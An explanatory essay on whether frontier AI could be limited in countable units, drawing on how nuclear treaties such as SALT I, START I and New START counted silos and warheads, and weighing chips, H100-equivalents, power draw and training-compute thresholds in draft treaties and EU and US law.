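# Can Frontier AI Capability Be Counted and Reduced in Units?

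## How arms treaties count weapons, and what AI offers to count

Arms-limitation treaties let states keep a class of weapon but cap how many each may hold. The United States and the Soviet Union began to cap their long-range nuclear forces in 1972, and the last such treaty, between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The two governments at first only froze their numbers, then later lowered them in steps. Every agreement needed a unit of account, the thing it counts and limits, such as a missile silo. Most also needed counting rules, the conventions that turn real equipment into a number, such as "each bomber counts as one warhead."

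Some researchers now ask whether states could limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in a similar way. To reduce it in steps, say by ten percent, the parties would first have to agree on a unit and on how much they have now. The unit would have to be narrower than AI as a whole. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military uses, liken AI to electricity and point out that a ban on all of it would resemble a nineteenth-century ban on industrialization, though they name computing hardware as one thing that states might restrict. The nuclear record is a good guide to what such a unit must do, because the first one negotiators chose had a serious flaw that took them nearly two decades to repair.

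### From silos to warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ran from November 1969 to May 1972. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, a great deal of research went into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Launchers were easier to count under that condition than warheads, because a satellite can photograph a large, fixed concrete silo but not a warhead inside the nose of a missile.

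The resulting accord, whose text appears in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both sides from starting new fixed silos for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. This left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618. The accord also capped missile tubes on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side could go above its base level, 656 tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. Each side checked the other by "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other remote intelligence, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The agreement did not cover missiles on mobile launchers, which are much harder to find and count.

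American engineers had begun to fit missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, and a missile with several of them can strike several separate targets. The United States had added no long-range missiles since 1967, but MIRVs gave it a lead in warheads. SALT I limited launchers but "did not address warhead numbers", according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, so both governments could enlarge their forces without building more silos, and they did. *Easing The Tensions*, a popular history, reports that the two arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads over the next decade, though not all of those were necessarily on MIRVed missiles. According to an official U.S. Department of Defense history, new Soviet missiles that complied with SALT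 I combined heavy payloads, better accuracy and MIRVs, and came to threaten Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

Negotiators first tried to fix this in SALT II, which the U.S. Senate never ratified. According to EBSCO's summary of the treaty, once either side had tested a system with MIRVs, every system of that type counted as having them. This rule meant that nobody had to look inside a missile.

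START I, the treaty that the two governments signed in 1991, developed the same idea into a full system of accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains how it worked. The parties did not count warheads at all. They counted launchers, assumed that each working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by a number of warheads that they had agreed to attribute to that type of missile:

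*counted missile warheads = the sum, over all missile types, of (deployed launchers of the type × warheads attributed to the type)*

In American data that the Acronym Institute published under these rules, 50 Peacekeeper missiles, at ten warheads each, counted as 500 warheads. Five hundred Minuteman IIIs counted as 1,200 warheads, an average of 2.4 per missile, because the treaty allowed a government to lower the number attributed to each missile at some bases but not others.

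The number of warheads attributed to a new type of missile was the largest number of reentry vehicles in any of its flight tests. The text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* closes some obvious loopholes. If a missile went through the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle during a test but released nothing, that still counted as one. Many new missiles also had a minimum count, based on what they could plausibly carry. This was 40 percent of the weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. A new missile that could throw 4,000 kilograms and was tested with a single 300-kilogram reentry vehicle would have counted as at least five warheads.

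Bombers counted as far fewer warheads than they could carry. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. American bombers with such cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and could carry up to 20, while Soviet ones counted as eight and could carry up to 16. The rates of ten and eight applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. The two governments negotiated these numbers, and both knew how far they were from the bombers' actual capacity.

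With a unit in hand, the parties could write down a schedule. Each side had held more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range forces before START I. The treaty brought the totals down in three stages:

| Months after entry into force | Deployed missiles and bombers | Attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 60 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 84 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

A shared database recorded the number, type and location of the weapons, and the parties updated it every six months. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the number of warheads attributed to each SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could never change, while the number for the submarine-launched SS-N-18 dropped from seven to three. Reductions appeared as differences between successive editions of the database. In figures from the Arms Control Association, the warheads attributed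 to American Poseidon missiles fell from 1,920 in September 1990 to 320 in July 1998.

To remove a silo from the count, a government had to dig it out to a depth of eight meters or blow it up to a depth of six. Until then, the silo counted as if it held a missile. The United States emptied 50 Peacekeeper silos by 2005 and 50 Minuteman silos by 2008 but destroyed none of them, so all 100 still counted toward its totals.

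New START, which took effect in 2011, came closer to counting actual warheads. The treaty text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* limits each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. For missiles, the treaty counted the reentry vehicles on board, recorded separately for each missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and pick one missile at random to check, or three bombers. The treaty still assigned bombers a number, one warhead each, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day and inspectors would always have found zero. The Congressional Research Service calls that number arbitrary.

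Both countries had met the limits by February 2018. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to observe the limits for another year, and that Russia's foreign minister said on February 11 that Moscow would stay within them as long as the United States did. On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). As of December 2026, no treaty caps either of the two largest arsenals, but the expired treaty's counting rules remain the most developed example of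 how rivals can agree on a number.

### Five tests for a unit of account

Five properties largely explain why some of these units were better than others, and each can be used to test a candidate unit from any field.

The parties to a treaty must first be able to tell the unit apart from everything else and count it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo looks like little else, while a fermenter may look the same from outside whether it produces beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Even for nuclear forces, the distinction required rules. Under New START, a bomber with nuclear equipment had to look different from a conventional bomber of the same type, and the two could not normally share an air base. A new missile began to count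 under the treaty when it first left the factory, and a new silo when workers first installed and closed its door.

The unit should also track the capability that matters to the other side. MIRVs are the standard example of failure, since two silos that looked the same from outside could threaten one target or ten. But the match need not be exact. FAS's *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's expiry, estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers, which New START counted as one warhead apiece. Both governments lived with that gap for 15 years, knowing roughly how large it was and that it applied to both of them. An unknown and growing error in the unit would be much worse than a known one.

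A unit also has to be stable, because one that tracks capability well when a treaty is signed can drift afterwards. SALT I ran for five years, and START I ran for 15, as did New START with its extension. Negotiators tried to keep the value of a silo steady by agreeing that its dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", and the American delegation settled for stating its own view. New START let each party raise the question of any "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. By 2019 American officials were complaining that Russia was developing several such weapons that the treaty would not count. Still, these changes came only as fast as missile programs moved. Test flights made them visible years ahead, so negotiators had time to add a new line to the database.

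The other side also has to be able to check the number, and this requirement conflicts with the need for a unit that tracks capability. Launchers are easy to count from orbit but are a poor measure of striking power. Warheads are a better measure, but checking them means opening up missiles, and every inspection reveals some secrets. New START therefore relied on inspecting a sample. If a government had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and all ten inspections in a year went to missiles picked at random from the whole force, the chance of at least one inspection exposing the cheating would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Detection would be far from certain, but that is a serious risk to run every year. Without inspections, the warhead count soon became less reliable. The U.S. State Department, which by then had only remote intelligence, reported in 2024 that Russia "may have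 exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of that year, while no one reported similar doubts about silos.

Finally, removing a unit should be slow to reverse. Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for how long a party that quits or breaks an agreement needs to regain the capability it gave up. The 2015 limits on Iran's centrifuges rested on the same idea. By this measure, removing some warheads was more valuable than removing others. The FAS analysis estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port in turn, and putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. Treaty drafters had this problem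 in mind. START I required a government that took more than two warheads off a type of missile to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, and New START's limit of 800 covered empty launchers as well as loaded ones.

No nuclear unit did well on all five tests. Silos did badly on tracking capability but very well on checking and reversal, while warheads did the opposite. Counting rules partly made up for these weaknesses, but the resulting counts were somewhat fictional. It is therefore reasonable to require of an AI treaty only a unit whose faults the parties can estimate and write rules to address.

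### What there is to count in AI

The candidates are easiest to understand in the order in which a developer meets them when building a model.

The first candidate for counting is the AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. Developers link thousands of them together in data centers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) with the same arithmetic speed. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. This counting rule resembles the one that counted a Peacekeeper missile as ten warheads.

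The arithmetic itself comes in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP per second measures speed. Training is the process that turns this arithmetic into a working model. The developer feeds a program enormous amounts of text and other data, the program makes predictions, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers slightly so that the next predictions come out better. The total FLOP spent on this is the training compute. It follows from the hardware and the time:

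*training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training*

Training on 10,000 H100s for 100 days would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This assumes that each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number formats common in training, and that a developer might achieve 40 percent of that over the 8.64 million seconds. Twenty thousand chips would reach the same total in 50 days, and 5,000 chips would need 200. Chips are therefore a stock, like launchers, and training compute is the amount of computation a developer performs with that stock over time. A treaty could cap the stock or set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Daley works through an example of a threshold in which the United States and China must declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let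 the other side monitor it.

Two developers who use the same amount of training compute may produce quite different models because one has better methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. To put hardware and methods on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If methods have become three times as efficient since the base year, the run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of about 10²⁶ FLOP, even though it uses the same chips and electricity as before.

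Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Weights are a natural candidate for counting because they are the closest thing in AI to a finished weapon in storage. The parties to a treaty could list the models above some level and agree to lock away or delete them.

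Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. It uses the same kinds of chips as training, and often the same ones. A developer can load one set of weights onto many chips, so a single model may work as thousands of copies in parallel, each on its own task. A limit on inference would cap how many copies run, or how much computing they use between them. Inference also matters because, as Daley notes, a model that spends more computation on reasoning before it answers can gain abilities that it did not show before, with no new training run.

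The last candidate is measured capability. The parties would test what a model can do, such as how often it completes difficult programming tasks or finds flaws in software, and limit models that score above an agreed level, without limiting the machinery itself. The nuclear equivalent would be limiting the damage a force could do. SALT I, START I and New START never tried to cap that damage directly and instead limited hardware as a proxy for it.

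## The case for counting chips

The case for counting chips resembles the case for counting missile silos. Outsiders cannot easily see what a model can do, but every frontier developer depends on expensive hardware made in very few factories. Supporters argue that if governments can count that hardware, they can limit AI without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the best-known version of the argument. It compares computing power with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. It argues that governments can detect large amounts of computing power, measure it and deny it to particular users, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. The paper also compares computing power to uranium. A state that wants a uranium bomb must enrich the metal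 in a large and unusual plant, so inspectors can watch a material and a few sites instead of everyone who understands the physics. Later proposals would have governments track high-end chips much as they track fissile material.

The comparison with enriched uranium is imperfect. Enriched uranium stays useful to a bomb-maker for centuries, while an AI chip lasts a few years and newer chips overtake it even sooner. Uranium also becomes part of the bomb, whereas a trained model can leave the chips it was trained on and run on others elsewhere.

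Still, the supply of chips is highly concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The largest systems are also so expensive that nobody would buy one by accident and few could buy one in secret. The Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, for a time the largest known, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading system of 2030 will contain two million chips and cost $200 billion.

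### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and restrict some research. The paper argues that governments could verify the cap because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how all of them are used.

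A companion draft on the website If Anyone Builds It gives the chip rules article by article, with commentary. Any set of interconnected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared facility, where inspectors from a new international agency could confirm that the chips were there and check how they were being used. Owners would keep their property. A large data center could stay where it was, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and work with it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The drafters think the chips need to be physically concentrated because current chips have only limited security features. They expect chips secure enough for remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop.

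The number 16 is based on how long that many H100s would take to reach the draft's limits on training compute. At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would need a week to reach the amount at which the draft starts to require approval, and two years to reach the amount it prohibits. A person with undeclared chips could therefore reach the first amount but would struggle to reach the second. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

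That second reason will weaken with time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would cost about $84,000, and many more people and small firms would own a cluster that the treaty covered. The drafters would let the agency revise the threshold, but they mostly expect to lower it, for example to eight H100-equivalents.

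The drafters acknowledge that 16 H100-equivalents is far below the size of site they are sure can be found. In their judgment, intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. One option in the commentary is to have the largest sites declared within ten days and those above 10,000 within the next thirty. This would match inspectors' growing ability to check, but it would also give a cheating government more time to hide chips. The drafters point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which permitted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

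The draft treaty regulates new chip production as well as existing chips. According to the commentary in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, member states could normally expect approval to buy chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years. They could not expect the same for chipmaking equipment, because a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave. In nuclear treaty terms, this reflects more concern about breakout from a factory than from a stockpile.

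These rules would produce an inventory much like START's database, but they would not require the totals to fall on a schedule, as START did. The draft uses the chip count to enforce other limits, and a country could comply while owning more chips every year.

### Chip tracking in "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, describes a chip scheme whose parts are much like those of MIRI's. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all the existing ones. They then move nearly all the chips into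 licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other side may audit.

Chip factories, their customers and the data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government stop the chips from running. As Astral Codex Ten points out, regulators already treat the makers and sellers of addictive medicines similarly.

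Plan A also considers whether someone could avoid the count by using ordinary devices. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. For now, then, AI chips are a distinct class, like silos and unlike fermenters. Plan A would reconsider this if production of consumer electronics were on course to double.

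Accounts of the plan often repeat that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's introduction, which adds that Washington could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips under audit. The plan's estimate does not support the claim about China's chips. Its supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the *world's* AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A comment under the AI Futures Project post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this passage. The range is an 80 percent interval, so it leaves some chance of a higher figure.

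Subtracting the 1.4 percent of the world's chips that are diverted leaves 98.6 percent, close to the popular figure of 98.5 percent. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the share of AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10 percent. If all the diverted chips came out of a Chinese share of that size, they would make up 14 percent of China's stock. So 98.5 percent fairly summarizes the plan's estimate for the world, but it is a poor guide to what one rival could know about the other. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, uses a different figure, "99 percent", which is roughly the share of AI computing power in large data centers that governments could declare.

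Plan A would not reduce the number of chips either. The stock would keep growing under supervision while governments hold back improvements in algorithms. The scenario comes closest to a chip quota later, when countries cap and trade computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Several readers of the announcement instead wanted a plan that relies mainly on restricting chips. One argued that governments are much better at controlling "physical objects" such as chips, factories and lithography machines than at policing research, and proposed dismantling the supply chain altogether. A defender of Plan A conceded in reply that this might be as good or better.

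### Ceilings that governments have already written

Numerical limits on chips have appeared in US regulation as well as in draft treaties. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, two of the rule's main provisions capped exports of computing power to the middle tier of countries and required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. One ceiling would have let an approved company buy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, so nobody learned how well the ceilings would have worked.

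A year later, in January 2026, the Trump administration set its own ceiling. Its rule allowed exports to China of chips that performed no better than Nvidia's H200, but limited the quantity to half of what American customers bought of the same product. The number of chips therefore depends on a forecast of American sales. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that the rule could allow up to 850,000. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated up to one million, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate of just under a million. Exporters also had to identify their buyers, send the chips to an outside laboratory for performance tests, and certify that their sales would not reduce supply to American customers.

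These rules show that officials can define a quantity of AI chips in law and make companies account for it, both of which a treaty would need. But a government can limit exports simply by refusing licenses. A treaty would also require it to limit its own stock and let a rival's inspectors into its data centers, and those terms would be the hardest to negotiate.

### How large the stock is

The parties would need a baseline to measure a reduction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch derives its estimates from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of its ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of some chips, and least certain for Amazon. They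 also leave out smaller manufacturers and don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Parties to a treaty could get more accurate figures by exchanging declarations, but each would probably start by comparing the other's declaration with an estimate of this kind.

The baseline would keep rising. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had grown 2.6 times over a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since January, it now stands at around 36 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google. Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly additions of capacity rose about sixfold, but Epoch AI finds that these additions have still risen about 2.5 times per year since 2024.

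Neither Washington nor Moscow was multiplying its arsenal when they signed START I, so warhead reductions lasted unless somebody reversed them. The stock of AI chips, however, is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. If the world's governments agreed today to remove a tenth of all AI chips but left the factories alone, new chips would make up the loss in about 40 days. A treaty that reduced chips in steps would therefore have to begin with a limit on production, as SALT I began with a ban on new silos. The narrow supply chain would make this limit easier to monitor, because the parties would have only a handful of advanced factories to watch.

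### What counts as one H100

All these totals depend on how analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares the chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)*

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their operations per second by 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times that many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method avoids the main problem with counting silos, because the total rises when someone replaces old chips with the same number of faster ones.

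But arithmetic speed is only one of the things that make a chip useful. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights out of memory again and again, and it often finishes its arithmetic before the next weights arrive. For that kind of work, the speed at which data moves out of memory, or memory bandwidth, can matter more than operations per second. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second, an H20 4.0, an H200 4.8 and a TPUv7 about 7.4, by the manufacturers' specifications. Dividing by the H100's figure gives a second set of H100-equivalents:

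| Chip | H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The two measures give nearly the same value for the TPUv7 but differ by a factor of eight for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under export rules that limited arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth is closer to how the H20 performs in use, since Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* puts it 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference. The same article describes Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s. Those orders amount to about 195,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed and over 1.5 million by memory bandwidth.

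A treaty would have the same problem. If MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents were measured by arithmetic speed, someone could link 106 H20s without declaring them, and that cluster would have the memory bandwidth of about 127 H100s. A limit on bandwidth alone would instead allow too much training capacity, because training depends more on arithmetic.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the H200 over six times the processing power of the H20. The Institute for Progress gives the B30A, a newer chip that Nvidia has proposed for China, more than twelve times the H20's. One B30A is therefore worth nearly two H200s by processing power. But the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, so a country would gain by taking the older chip by that measure.

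Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an operation. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation is especially fast with 4-bit ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would outproduce China in AI computing power by 21 to 49 times in 2026, depending on whether it used Blackwell's 8-bit or 4-bit speed. American export rules partly account for this with "total processing performance", which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Peak figures are also only specifications on paper. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time, performed 60 percent as well as an H100.

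Chips can still be counted. A treaty could list an agreed value for each chip model, as START I did for missiles and bombers. There are few enough models for that to be practical. The parties could also give each chip two values and set two limits, or use whichever value was higher.

The error also grows over time, which is a harder problem. Forecasters have begun to use different measures for different work. The AI Futures Project's 2025 *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, measures most computing power by processing performance but uses memory bandwidth for the inference that runs AI research agents. Epoch has since built an inference index that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. A table of values based on arithmetic alone would have missed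 that year's 77 percent rise in inference capacity per counted unit. The parties would need to revise the table often, and every revision would help one side more than the other.

### Limits in gigawatts

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger has proposed limiting AI by electrical power, which avoids relying on chip specifications. A cap in gigawatts would be simple to state and relatively easy to check. Large data centers need substations and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images, and utilities already meter the data centers' electricity use.

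Even a count in gigawatts needs a rule for what to measure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that these chips required over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. But Epoch calculates chip power from the chips' maximum sustained draw, and a whole data center typically draws about twice as much. A treaty that specified 10 gigawatts without defining whether to measure the chips or the whole data center would leave room for a twofold disagreement. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the worldwide draw at tens of gigawatts.

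Power also tracks computing poorly over time, since newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. At that rate, the computing power per gigawatt grows by about a third each year. A country that kept to a fixed power limit for five years could still roughly quadruple its computing power by replacing its chips. Limits on missile silos had the same weakness, because MIRVs let each missile carry several warheads. A power meter also cannot distinguish AI from ordinary cloud computing or cryptocurrency mining, so the parties would still have to inspect the inside of the building.

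Power consumption would probably serve better as a check on a chip count than as a replacement for one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a site that declares 100,000 of them should draw at most about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If it steadily draws 300 megawatts, inspectors have good reason to ask what undeclared equipment it holds.

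## The case for counting training compute

Governments worry about the creation of more powerful models. A limit on training compute comes closer to that concern than a chip inventory does, because it applies to the training itself rather than to what a country could train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. Belfield thinks regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of those only after training, or even after release, so they use compute as a stand-in.

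### Two ways to estimate a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain two methods that developers can use. One starts from the size of the model and its training data:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. One model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters and learned from 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10¹³), or about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

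The other method multiplies chips, speed, utilization and time, as in the formula given earlier. Another model in the guidelines took 370,000 H100-hours to train. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission assumes that the developer achieved half of that. The total is 370,000 × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The first method relies on what a developer discloses about its model and data, while the second can use logs and electricity records from the data center. Inspectors could therefore check one against the other, and would sometimes find a mismatch. The model with 370,000 hours of H100 time has only a billion parameters. For the two methods to agree, it would have had to train on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran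 far below half speed or spent many of those hours on something else. The first formula also applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of them at a time, only the parameters in use count.

The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

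Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to provoke harmful behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The notice can be due before training begins, because developers plan their chip use well ahead. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite the compute, but must prove it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports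 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California and New York have set a higher threshold, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act requires every developer above the threshold to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

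None of these laws caps training compute. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP as long as it does the required testing and reporting.

A rough measure may be good enough for this purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, calls compute thresholds one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. A developer whose harmless model is caught by the threshold loses some time and money, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model on other grounds if the threshold misses it. However, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked experts about 98 statements, found them divided on the role of compute thresholds, though they generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold for different purposes.

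Thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Belfield (2024) expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would cover only a few frontier systems. Raising a threshold is easy enough when it only determines who must file paperwork. If a treaty banned training runs above the threshold, raising it would allow everyone to build larger models, so each update would mean renegotiating the treaty's central term.

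### Thresholds that would ban training

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Before a monitored run, the developer would hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's new international agency could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

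These limits are low by current standards. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. The ban would have stopped both. The largest known training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶, five hundred times the proposed maximum. A run at the maximum would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

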